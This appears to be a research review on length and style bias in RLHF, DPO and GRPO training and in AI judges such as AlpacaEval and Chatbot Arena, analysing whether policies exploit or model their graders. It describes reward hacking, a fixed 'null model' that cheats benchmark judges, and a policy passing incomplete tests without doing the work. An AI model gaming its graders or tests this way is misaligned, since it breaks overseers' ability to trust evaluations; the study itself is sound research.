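The policy never saw the planted pairs. It received only scores or rankings for its own answers, but it still picked up a preference that a few hundred examples had created. Zhang and colleagues point out that formatting is much easier to change than the quality of an answer, and the same goes for length. If a policy already uses a list in a third of its answers, every batch contains some answers with lists and some without, so training has plenty of opportunities to favour lists even if the policy hasn't worked out that its grader likes them.

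### Length growth without a live grader

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so no grader ever evaluates the policy's own answers. Average length still rose when Singhal and colleagues used DPO on their three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in a small model, Pythia 2.8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training on these differences of 5 to 8%, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

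DPO treats the policy as if it contained a reward model, with an implicit reward of $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is high if training has made the answer more probable. To correct for length, Park and colleagues add a term $\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This term already accounts for part of a labeller's preference for a longer answer, so the policy needs to change less to fit that preference and more to fit a preference for a shorter one.

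On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked then, while length kept rising. With the correction, length grew little and the win rate rose steadily through two passes. The final policy won more often than the uncorrected one, its answers were almost half as long, and its KL divergence from the starting model was less than 40% as large. As with *ODIN*, the policy seems to have improved in other ways once it could no longer gain easily from length.

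To investigate why answers grow so much longer than those in the training data, Park and colleagues tested how closely the implicit reward tracked length. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the bias appears mainly outside the training data, as it does when a policy exploits an ordinary reward model.

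The 30 to 46% in this comparison is probably an overestimate of the length bias. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and when the policy itself wrote the answer, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards in any policy that training has moved away from its starting point, even one with no preference for length. The dataset's answers come from elsewhere and don't have this tendency. The doubling in answer length is not in doubt.

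*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that outputs grow longer under DPO because its loss function is inherently sensitive to length. The paper's corrected version of DPO reduced output length by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

The overshoot is a little easier to explain as a crude habit than as an accurate model of the labellers. They preferred answers a few tokens longer on average, and nothing in their choices suggested that they wanted twice as much text. The policy may have become less likely to stop, as it may have on WebGPT, where PPO's answers exceeded the length limit used in training. An exaggerated belief about the labellers would also explain the overshoot.

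Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In mathematics, the grader can be a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the answer's length. Answers still tend to get longer during this training, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of better reasoning.

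Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, attribute part of the growth in answer length to the way GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. Suppose two wrong answers deserve the same total penalty of 1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives a penalty of 0.01, and each token of the long one only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the same averaging favours brevity.

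Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with a second one that gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both standard GRPO and the corrected version. Under standard GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and finds, with a simpler training method, that including incorrect answers in training makes outputs longer. The size of the effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step, and larger in GSPO, a variant that weights whole answers instead of single tokens.

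The same division appears in several open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. It may have contributed to their results, but it can't be the main cause, because an effect of the software alone should also have lengthened answers in the harmlessness and balanced Stack runs.

When a policy becomes wordier, researchers therefore have to consider the optimiser as well as the grader as a possible cause. If responses grew longer because the loss was divided by the number of tokens, that growth isn't evidence that the policy exploited a grader's preference, let alone that it represented one.

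### Reward bias substitution

The repairs described so far aim at length alone, and most of their evaluations ask only whether answers became shorter and whether a judge still liked them. Lamparth and colleagues looked at what else changed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using a recent Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

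$R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Four policies were trained at each of three $\lambda$ values (0, 4 and 8). At $\lambda = 8$, 34 extra tokens reduced the reward by 2.7 points.

The table compares policies trained without a penalty with those trained under the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
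|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | no change | no change |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but the policies also became more confident while getting more facts wrong. RLHF by itself did not cause this, because training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's levels. GRPO's own effect on length is also an unlikely explanation, because every run used GRPO.

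Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and the policy comes to exploit another. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages qualifications such as "I may be wrong about the date" because they take up tokens, and an answer without them sounds more confident. If the reward model favours a confident tone, dropping the qualifications increases the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident.

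The results support the first part of this explanation better than the rest. The penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy, but one need not have caused the other. The model may also have made more mistakes because it had less room to recall related facts before committing to an answer, which would explain why multiple-choice accuracy held up. In that case, some of the lost accuracy came from removing useful length, not from a new exploit.

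Their framework distinguishes these outcomes by comparing the policy that training would produce with the original reward to the one it would produce with the corrected reward. The comparison covers the true quality of answers and the spurious features that the correction doesn't target.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
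| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues place their length penalty in the bottom-right cell. A contaminated success is perhaps the easiest outcome to overlook because the policy has improved, so nobody has a reason to check what else changed.

#### Why audit data can't detect it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Developers might check that the model's scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer in most pairs. But the policy learns from its own answers, which can differ from the audit set in important ways.

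Suppose two developers apply the same length correction to the same reward model and test it on the same audit set. Their audit results are identical because the audit doesn't involve either developer's language model. The first developer's language model hedges equally in short and long answers, while the second's hedges only in long ones. Training shifts both models towards shorter answers. The first model's confidence stays the same, but the second becomes more confident because its short answers were already confident.

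Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version. They construct four cases that share the same audit data, reward model, correction and true reward, and differ only in the reference model that training starts from. Training produces a successful correction in one case, a contaminated success in another, a substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. Every statistic computed from the audit data is the same in all four cases, even if the audit includes the true quality of every answer, so more audit data of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

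Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the answers that policies write after training with the original reward and with the corrected one, if they can measure true quality and every spurious feature of interest on both sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or a best-of-N test in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. They suggest using at least two reference models and tracking confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length. Such a test only covers the features that somebody thought to measure.

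Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, it left the four most capable models with a bias towards short answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. When one of the corrected models was used to select among sampled solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

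Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in the published results or when they repeated the test. Twelve others found that trained policies had improved but did not measure the other features needed to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident trained policies had become. The survey shows only that the evidence for these corrections is compatible with several of the outcomes in the table, not that the corrections failed.

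It is also hard to predict how a length penalty will change a policy's other behavior. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly, although there was reason to think a penalty might increase it. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

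### From a new exploit to a model of the grader

When a policy loses the reward for length and turns to confidence, the training procedure offers a simpler explanation than the idea that the policy is searching for another way to please its grader. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and by chance some contain fewer hedges than others. Those answers lose less to the length penalty, and they also score higher if the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone. GRPO then makes similar answers slightly more probable. After 600 such steps the policy writes short, confident answers. All the information about what the grader rewards came through the scores, one update at a time, and the policy never needed to store it as a belief about a grader.

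The experiments also don't follow a single policy through a change of reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained separate policies for each strength of penalty, and Singhal and colleagues did the same for each intervention. The comparisons can therefore show what each reward produces, but not how a policy that has already learned to write at length responds when the reward stops favoring length.

Changing the reward halfway through a run would be a better test, but the optimiser would still confound the result. From the first update after the change, it would push the policy towards whatever now scored well, which is also how a policy would shift if it had noticed the change and adapted. Even a quick shift wouldn't show that the policy had noticed, since the new exploit could already have been common among its samples. Only a test that changes the policy's belief about its grader while the weights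 stay fixed can separate adaptation by the policy from the optimiser's effect.

None of this counts against grader-tracking. A policy that represented its grader would also have become more confident and given shorter responses under Lamparth and colleagues' penalty, and training might have changed its representation of the grader as well as its behavior. A rich model of the grader is least plausible for the policy trained on the length formula, because there was almost nothing to model beyond a target number of tokens. Training on the formula matched the win rates from training on the learned reward model, so such gains don't require a policy to represent much about its grader. But a policy trained on human preferences had more to learn about its grader and may have learned it.

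## Judge scores that hold length equal

Most of the win rates in these training experiments come from language models acting as judges, which can also have a length bias. If a policy writes longer answers after training and wins more often, part of the gain may come from the judge's bias toward long answers. Since 2024, several public leaderboards have tried to remove this part by estimating how the judge or voter would have decided if the answers had been equally long.

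### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The evaluated model answers each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with a baseline answer, also generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The two answers appear in random order. The judge estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

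AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because the human annotators in their data also preferred longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this became a problem once people used the benchmark as a leaderboard, since a model can probably exploit the judge's biases further than it could those of people.

Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

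$$q(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers that the evaluated model $m$ and the baseline $b$ give to instruction $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model term measures how much better $m$ is than $b$ overall. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, and the $\psi$ values describe how much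 each model's results depend on that difficulty.

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the benchmark had only two instructions, and the evaluated model were somewhat weaker than the baseline (a model term of −0.5) with a length coefficient of 1. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first instruction and half a standard deviation longer on the second.

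| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length term | tanh(1) = 0.76 | tanh(0.5) = 0.46 |
| Instruction term | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Predicted preference with the length term | 59% | 42% |
| Predicted preference without it | 40% | 31% |

The model's average win rate against the baseline is 50% with the length term, which makes the two look equally good, and 36% without it.

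### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length can change the scores by asking several models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as they could without leaving out necessary information. The table gives win rates in per cent for three of the models.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: no request | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: no request | Corrected: detailed |
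|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points but its corrected rate by only 10. For Mixtral, the correction removed almost all of the difference, but Claude 2.1's corrected rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. The regression may have removed too little of the length effect for Claude. The detailed answers may also have been better, since a model trying to be concise can leave out something useful.

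Dubois and colleagues also compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Arena voters also like long answers, so a score that correlates with their votes may still be biased toward length. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 preferred long answers more strongly than the voters did. Word counts from Zhang and colleagues support this. On AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words and the ones it rejected averaged 239, a difference of 36%. In the Arena, the answers voters preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160, a difference of 20%. The comparison is rough because the two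 datasets contain different prompts and models.

The correction also changed the ranking. Proprietary models, whose answers were often shorter, mostly rose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues found the biggest losses in rank among open models that had gone through RLHF. One Mistral model trained with DPO, which wrote 28% more than the baseline, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

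They consider these losses consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But a developer who never looked at AlpacaEval could produce the same result by training against a reward model that also favours long answers. Even without RLHF, a model can lose places. Guanaco-13B, trained only to imitate good answers, lost 12, although it was near the bottom of the leaderboard, where half a percentage point was enough to move it that far.

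### What the regression assumes

The regression estimates the corrected win rate from answers at the lengths the models chose, without shortening any answer and having the judge score it again. If a model writes more because it has more to say, and wins for that reason, the regression can attribute those wins to length and remove credit for useful detail. The correction also assumes that equal length is the right basis for comparison, which Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation. If an answer is short because it leaves out half of the explanation, it's unclear what the same answer would look like at full length.

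The regression may also have little data near equal length. It estimates $\phi_{m,b}$ for each model separately, from how the judge's verdicts vary with the length of that model's answers. If nearly all of the model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the tanh function is close to 1 for almost all of them, and the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of length from the model's general strength. Singhal and colleagues' buckets had much the same problem on WebGPT, where few answers from the two models were similar in length.

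Dubois and colleagues show that the estimate can also err in the other direction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejected the fragments, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. But a simple regression attributed these losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published version of the regression includes a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced this figure to 12.2%.

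Another limitation is that length is the only feature of style in the equation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. An unbiased judge would choose each version about 50% of the time. If a policy stopped padding its answers and started using bold text, its corrected score would still include the advantage from bold text, so training towards that score risks reward bias substitution.

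Developers use the corrected score to choose training methods. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) broke more than ten variants of DPO into components and tested which ones helped, with AlpacaEval as a main measure. The combined method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%. Some of that gain may come from better content and some from style that the correction doesn't remove, and the score doesn't measure the two separately.

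### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model that the Arena uses to turn votes into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The $\beta$ values are the strengths of the two models, each $z_k$ is a difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that difference affects votes. The style features are the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The length feature is $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, up to a rescaling, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

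Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had a much smaller effect. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, but the Arena fits one for all of them. In the Arena, a model whose long answers are informative therefore loses as much credit for length as one that pads. Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, but the regression cannot identify the explanation as the cause of both.

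Voters' preference for style seems to be lasting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found strong preferences for length and formatting on a separate leaderboard based on human votes. But the effect depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

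### When the developers know the evaluator

A model can suit its evaluator because its developers made it that way. In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 models and entered a version of one of them, Maverick, in Chatbot Arena. At the launch, Meta described the entry as an experimental chat version and advertised its Arena score of 1417. LMArena, which runs the site, later said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison (2025) quotes both Meta's announcement and LMArena's statement on his blog.

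It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. Meta replied that it was trying out many versions. LMArena changed its policy, added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons.

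The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version of Maverick consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons. The platform later extended its style control to emojis and emotional tone. Arena reports that the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped in rank, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. So controlling for length and formatting alone had left some of the benefit of Maverick's style in its score.

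This doesn't require Maverick to have known anything about Arena voters. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with slightly different habits, tests them all on voters and publishes the one that wins most often. The published version will suit the voters better than the average version does, even though none of the ten contains a representation of voters. The information about what voters like is in the test results, which the developer uses to choose a version. LMArena's statement gives the purpose of Meta's customisation but not the method, so Meta may have done something like this, or it may have trained the model on human preferences in the usual way. Maverick may also have learned something about voters.

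*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant output whatever the instruction, achieved top-ranked win rates on several automatic benchmarks, including length-controlled AlpacaEval. A fixed text has no beliefs about a judge, and the researchers who designed this one supplied all the knowledge of how to exploit the judge. The attack provides little evidence about what ordinary training produces, but it does prove that a system can earn a high length-controlled score without representing its grader.

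### Length bias in current judges

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer judges differ from it and from one another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the lowest recent estimates in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length was below 0.011.

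These values are surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge should somewhat prefer longer answers when they are more complete. A correlation near zero could also result from opposite tendencies that cancel out, such as preferring detail on some pairs and disliking padding on others. Norman and colleagues used a single grading prompt, and another might give different results.

Tests that deliberately change the length of an answer find larger effects. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

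| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative values could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Llama and Claude is too large to explain that way. In 25 other pairs, one answer broke off early, and each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges with little or no preference for expanded answers could still recognise when a longer answer was better.

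Soumik found a stronger bias towards formatting. Four of the five judges clearly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Correcting such judges' scores for length alone would leave most of the advantage of style.

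Judges released in 2026 seem to penalize padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions in which one answer was clearer than the other. They had GPT-4 Turbo pad one answer and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when a judge sees the same pair twice. The prompt told every judge to ignore length. When the better answer was padded, all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrongly stopped preferring it often enough to count as biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding.

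Earlier tests would have missed this bias against padding because they padded only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding would still choose the better answer and so look unbiased. It is debatable, though, whether the new judges are making a mistake. The better answer was better mainly because it was clear, and padding can make it less clear.

Weaker judges remain easier to sway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests judges by adding the same harmless filler text to answers. The rate of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges that assess both images and text strongly favour a wordier answer with the same meaning, and that these judges are more vulnerable to wordiness than to answer order.

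Length bias has to be measured separately for each judge, and it can favor either longer or shorter answers. If a judge gives padded answers lower scores, correcting for length could raise a wordy policy's win rate.

### What a large gap implies

In the worked example, a policy trained with RLHF has a raw win rate of 50% and a corrected rate of 36%. The policy may have a fixed length habit that the judge happens to reward. It may instead have a cue-dependent habit, which the judge would also reward if AlpacaEval's instructions contain the cues, as is likely if they resemble the training prompts. Or it may be grader-tracking and have correctly predicted that its grader rewards long answers. The gap is 14 points under all three explanations, as long as the policy writes the same answers.

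The regression can't separate them because, like the NRG, it depends only on the answers and their scores. Setting the length term to zero changes the calculation after the policy has written its answers, so the policy never faces a grader that ignores length and never learns that one exists.

A gap between raw and length-corrected win rates need not come from training. When a prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo for detail, its raw win rate was 13 points above its corrected one because it had followed the instruction. A small gap doesn't count against the idea that a policy models its grader. A policy that correctly believes its grader prefers short answers would write short ones, and the correction would not lower its win rate.

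## What rewarding long answers selects for in theory

The reward in RLHF depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer, which limits what rewarding long answers can select for.

### How the reward enters an update

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. In simplified form, they move the policy's weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

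Here $J$ is the average reward, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. The weights move in that direction if the answer scores above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it scores below.

During training, the reward only scales the updates to the policy's weights. The policy's input is the prompt and what it has written so far, without the score, so it doesn't have to represent the score or its source. A policy that writes long answers out of habit therefore gets the same reward as one that predicts what the grader will prefer, if both produce the same answers.

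What an update strengthens depends on what happens inside the policy. Consider a toy policy that chooses between a long and a short answer, with log-odds $h + w g$ of choosing the long one. The weight $h$ is a habit that doesn't depend on $g$. The signal $g$ is +1 when the policy represents its grader as preferring long answers, −1 when it represents the grader as preferring short ones, and 0 when it represents no grader. The weight $w$ sets how much $g$ affects the choice. Both weights start at zero, and the grader always rewards long answers.

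If $g$ is 0 throughout training, changing $w$ has no effect on the answers, so only $h$ grows. If $g$ is +1 throughout, $w$ and $h$ have identical gradients and grow together. The table shows how often each policy writes the long answer once training has brought the log-odds to 2.

| Signal during training | $h$ | $w$ | Believes the grader prefers long answers | Represents no grader | Believes the grader prefers short answers |
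|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent ($g = 0$) | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Present ($g = +1$) | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

At the end of training, both policies wrote long answers 88% of the time and earned the same reward. One has a fixed length habit, while the other has equal parts habit and tendency to track its grader. If the signal $g$ had been 0.1 instead of 1, it would have accounted for only about 1% of the shift, because a weaker signal trains its weight more slowly and has less effect through that weight. Real networks are far more complicated, but reward still strengthens whatever was already contributing to the answer.

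PPO complicates this picture slightly because it also trains a critic, which predicts the reward while the answer is still incomplete. If the critic shares layers with the policy, training builds a forecast of the reward into those layers. But the policy doesn't have to use that forecast to choose its words. Many PPO implementations keep the critic separate, and GRPO has no critic.

### The best policy under a reward for length

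The best policy under the KL penalty gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. This policy is easy to work out when the reward $R$ depends only on length.

Say that the lengths of the reference model's answers to some prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The reward is 0.005 points per token, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the probability of each length $\ell$ by $e^{0.005\ell/0.1} = e^{0.05\ell}$:

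$$e^{-(\ell - 200)^2/(2 \cdot 3600)} \cdot e^{0.05\,\ell} \;\propto\; e^{-(\ell - 380)^2/(2 \cdot 3600)}$$

The result is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean has moved by

$$\frac{0.005 \times 3600}{0.1} = 180 \text{ tokens}$$

The average answer now has 380 tokens, and only about one in 740 of the reference model's answers was at least that long. The reward rises by 0.9 points, and the KL penalty offsets 0.45 of that. The calculation has no term for a grader, and the policy has to learn only one number about length.

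The size of the shift depends on the variance of the reference model's lengths, here 60² = 3600. The same reward lengthens answers by 5 tokens on an arithmetic prompt where the standard deviation is 10 tokens, and by 500 on a request for advice where it is 100. (Real reward curves flatten, as Zhao and colleagues found, so 500 is too high in practice.) The reward per token is the same on every prompt, so the difference comes from how much the reference model's lengths already varied. An observer might wrongly conclude that the policy has learned on which prompts its grader prefers more detail.

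Rewarding length also changes other features of the answers. Since all answers of a given length receive the same reward, the optimal policy gives them the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. The trained policy will therefore do more often whatever the reference model tends to do in its longer answers. If the number of qualifications in an answer has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with length, and the relationship is linear, the average answer gains three qualifications, although the reward does not depend on them. This may partly explain why Singhal and colleagues' length formula improved answers as much as a learned reward model did.

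### When knowing the grader pays

If a policy earns the same reward from a habit of writing long answers as from a representation of the grader, the reward does not favour the representation. It does so only when knowing about the grader leads the policy to a higher-scoring answer.

Suppose one of ten graders, chosen at random, scores each answer. Nine of them give 1 point to a long answer and 0 to a short one, and the tenth does the reverse. A policy that always writes long answers earns 0.9 points on average. If the prompt shows which grader will score the answer, a policy that uses this information earns 1.0.

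The advantage of 0.1 points requires that graders differ and that something in the prompt distinguishes them. If all ten graders prefer long answers, always writing at length already earns 1.0, so information about the grader adds nothing. If the graders differ but the prompt doesn't distinguish them, no policy can do better than 0.9. More generally, when a share $p$ of graders prefers long answers, a perfect cue raises the score by the smaller of $p$ and $1 - p$, so it helps most when graders are evenly split.

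The cue also has to be reliable. If it identifies the grader's preference correctly 95% of the time, following it earns an average reward of 0.95. At 85%, following it earns less than always writing long answers. A policy trained mostly against one kind of grader should therefore ignore weak evidence that it is facing another.

Ordinary RLHF offers little of this advantage. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT no doubt differed in how much detail they liked, but the reward model combined their preferences into a single score before the policy learned from them. The prompts did not identify a labeller, so what the score rewarded varied only with the prompt and the answer.

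Even where the advantage exists, a policy can gain it without any belief about a grader. If the tenth grader's prompts always begin with the words "Quick question", a policy can earn the full 1.0 by following a rule that shortens answers after those words. This kind of cue-dependent habit fails only when the cues are too varied for separate rules, for example if every prompt comes with a newly written description of the person who will score the answer. The policy then has to work out from the description what that person would like.

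A policy that treats the description as an instruction would do equally well. A grader-tracking policy can earn more reward than policies that rely on habit or obedience only if graders reward something other than what the prompt asks for, in ways it can predict. This could plausibly happen in a programming task with incomplete tests, where a policy that correctly guesses what the tests check can pass them without doing all of the work.

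### Does every trained policy encode its grader?

The same mathematics supplies an argument for the opposite conclusion. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to derive DPO.

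In the length example, the first term is $0.005\,\ell - 1.45$, so anyone with access to both models and $\beta$ can recover the grader's reward per token exactly. The argument is that if this works for every optimal policy, then every such policy encodes its grader, and RLHF simply produces policies that track their graders.

The identity is correct, and it shows that the trained policy carries incomplete information about its grader. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by it. Someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can therefore recover only the ratio of reward to $\beta$, here 0.05 per token. Actual training also stops short of the optimum, so we can at best approximate the grader from a real policy.

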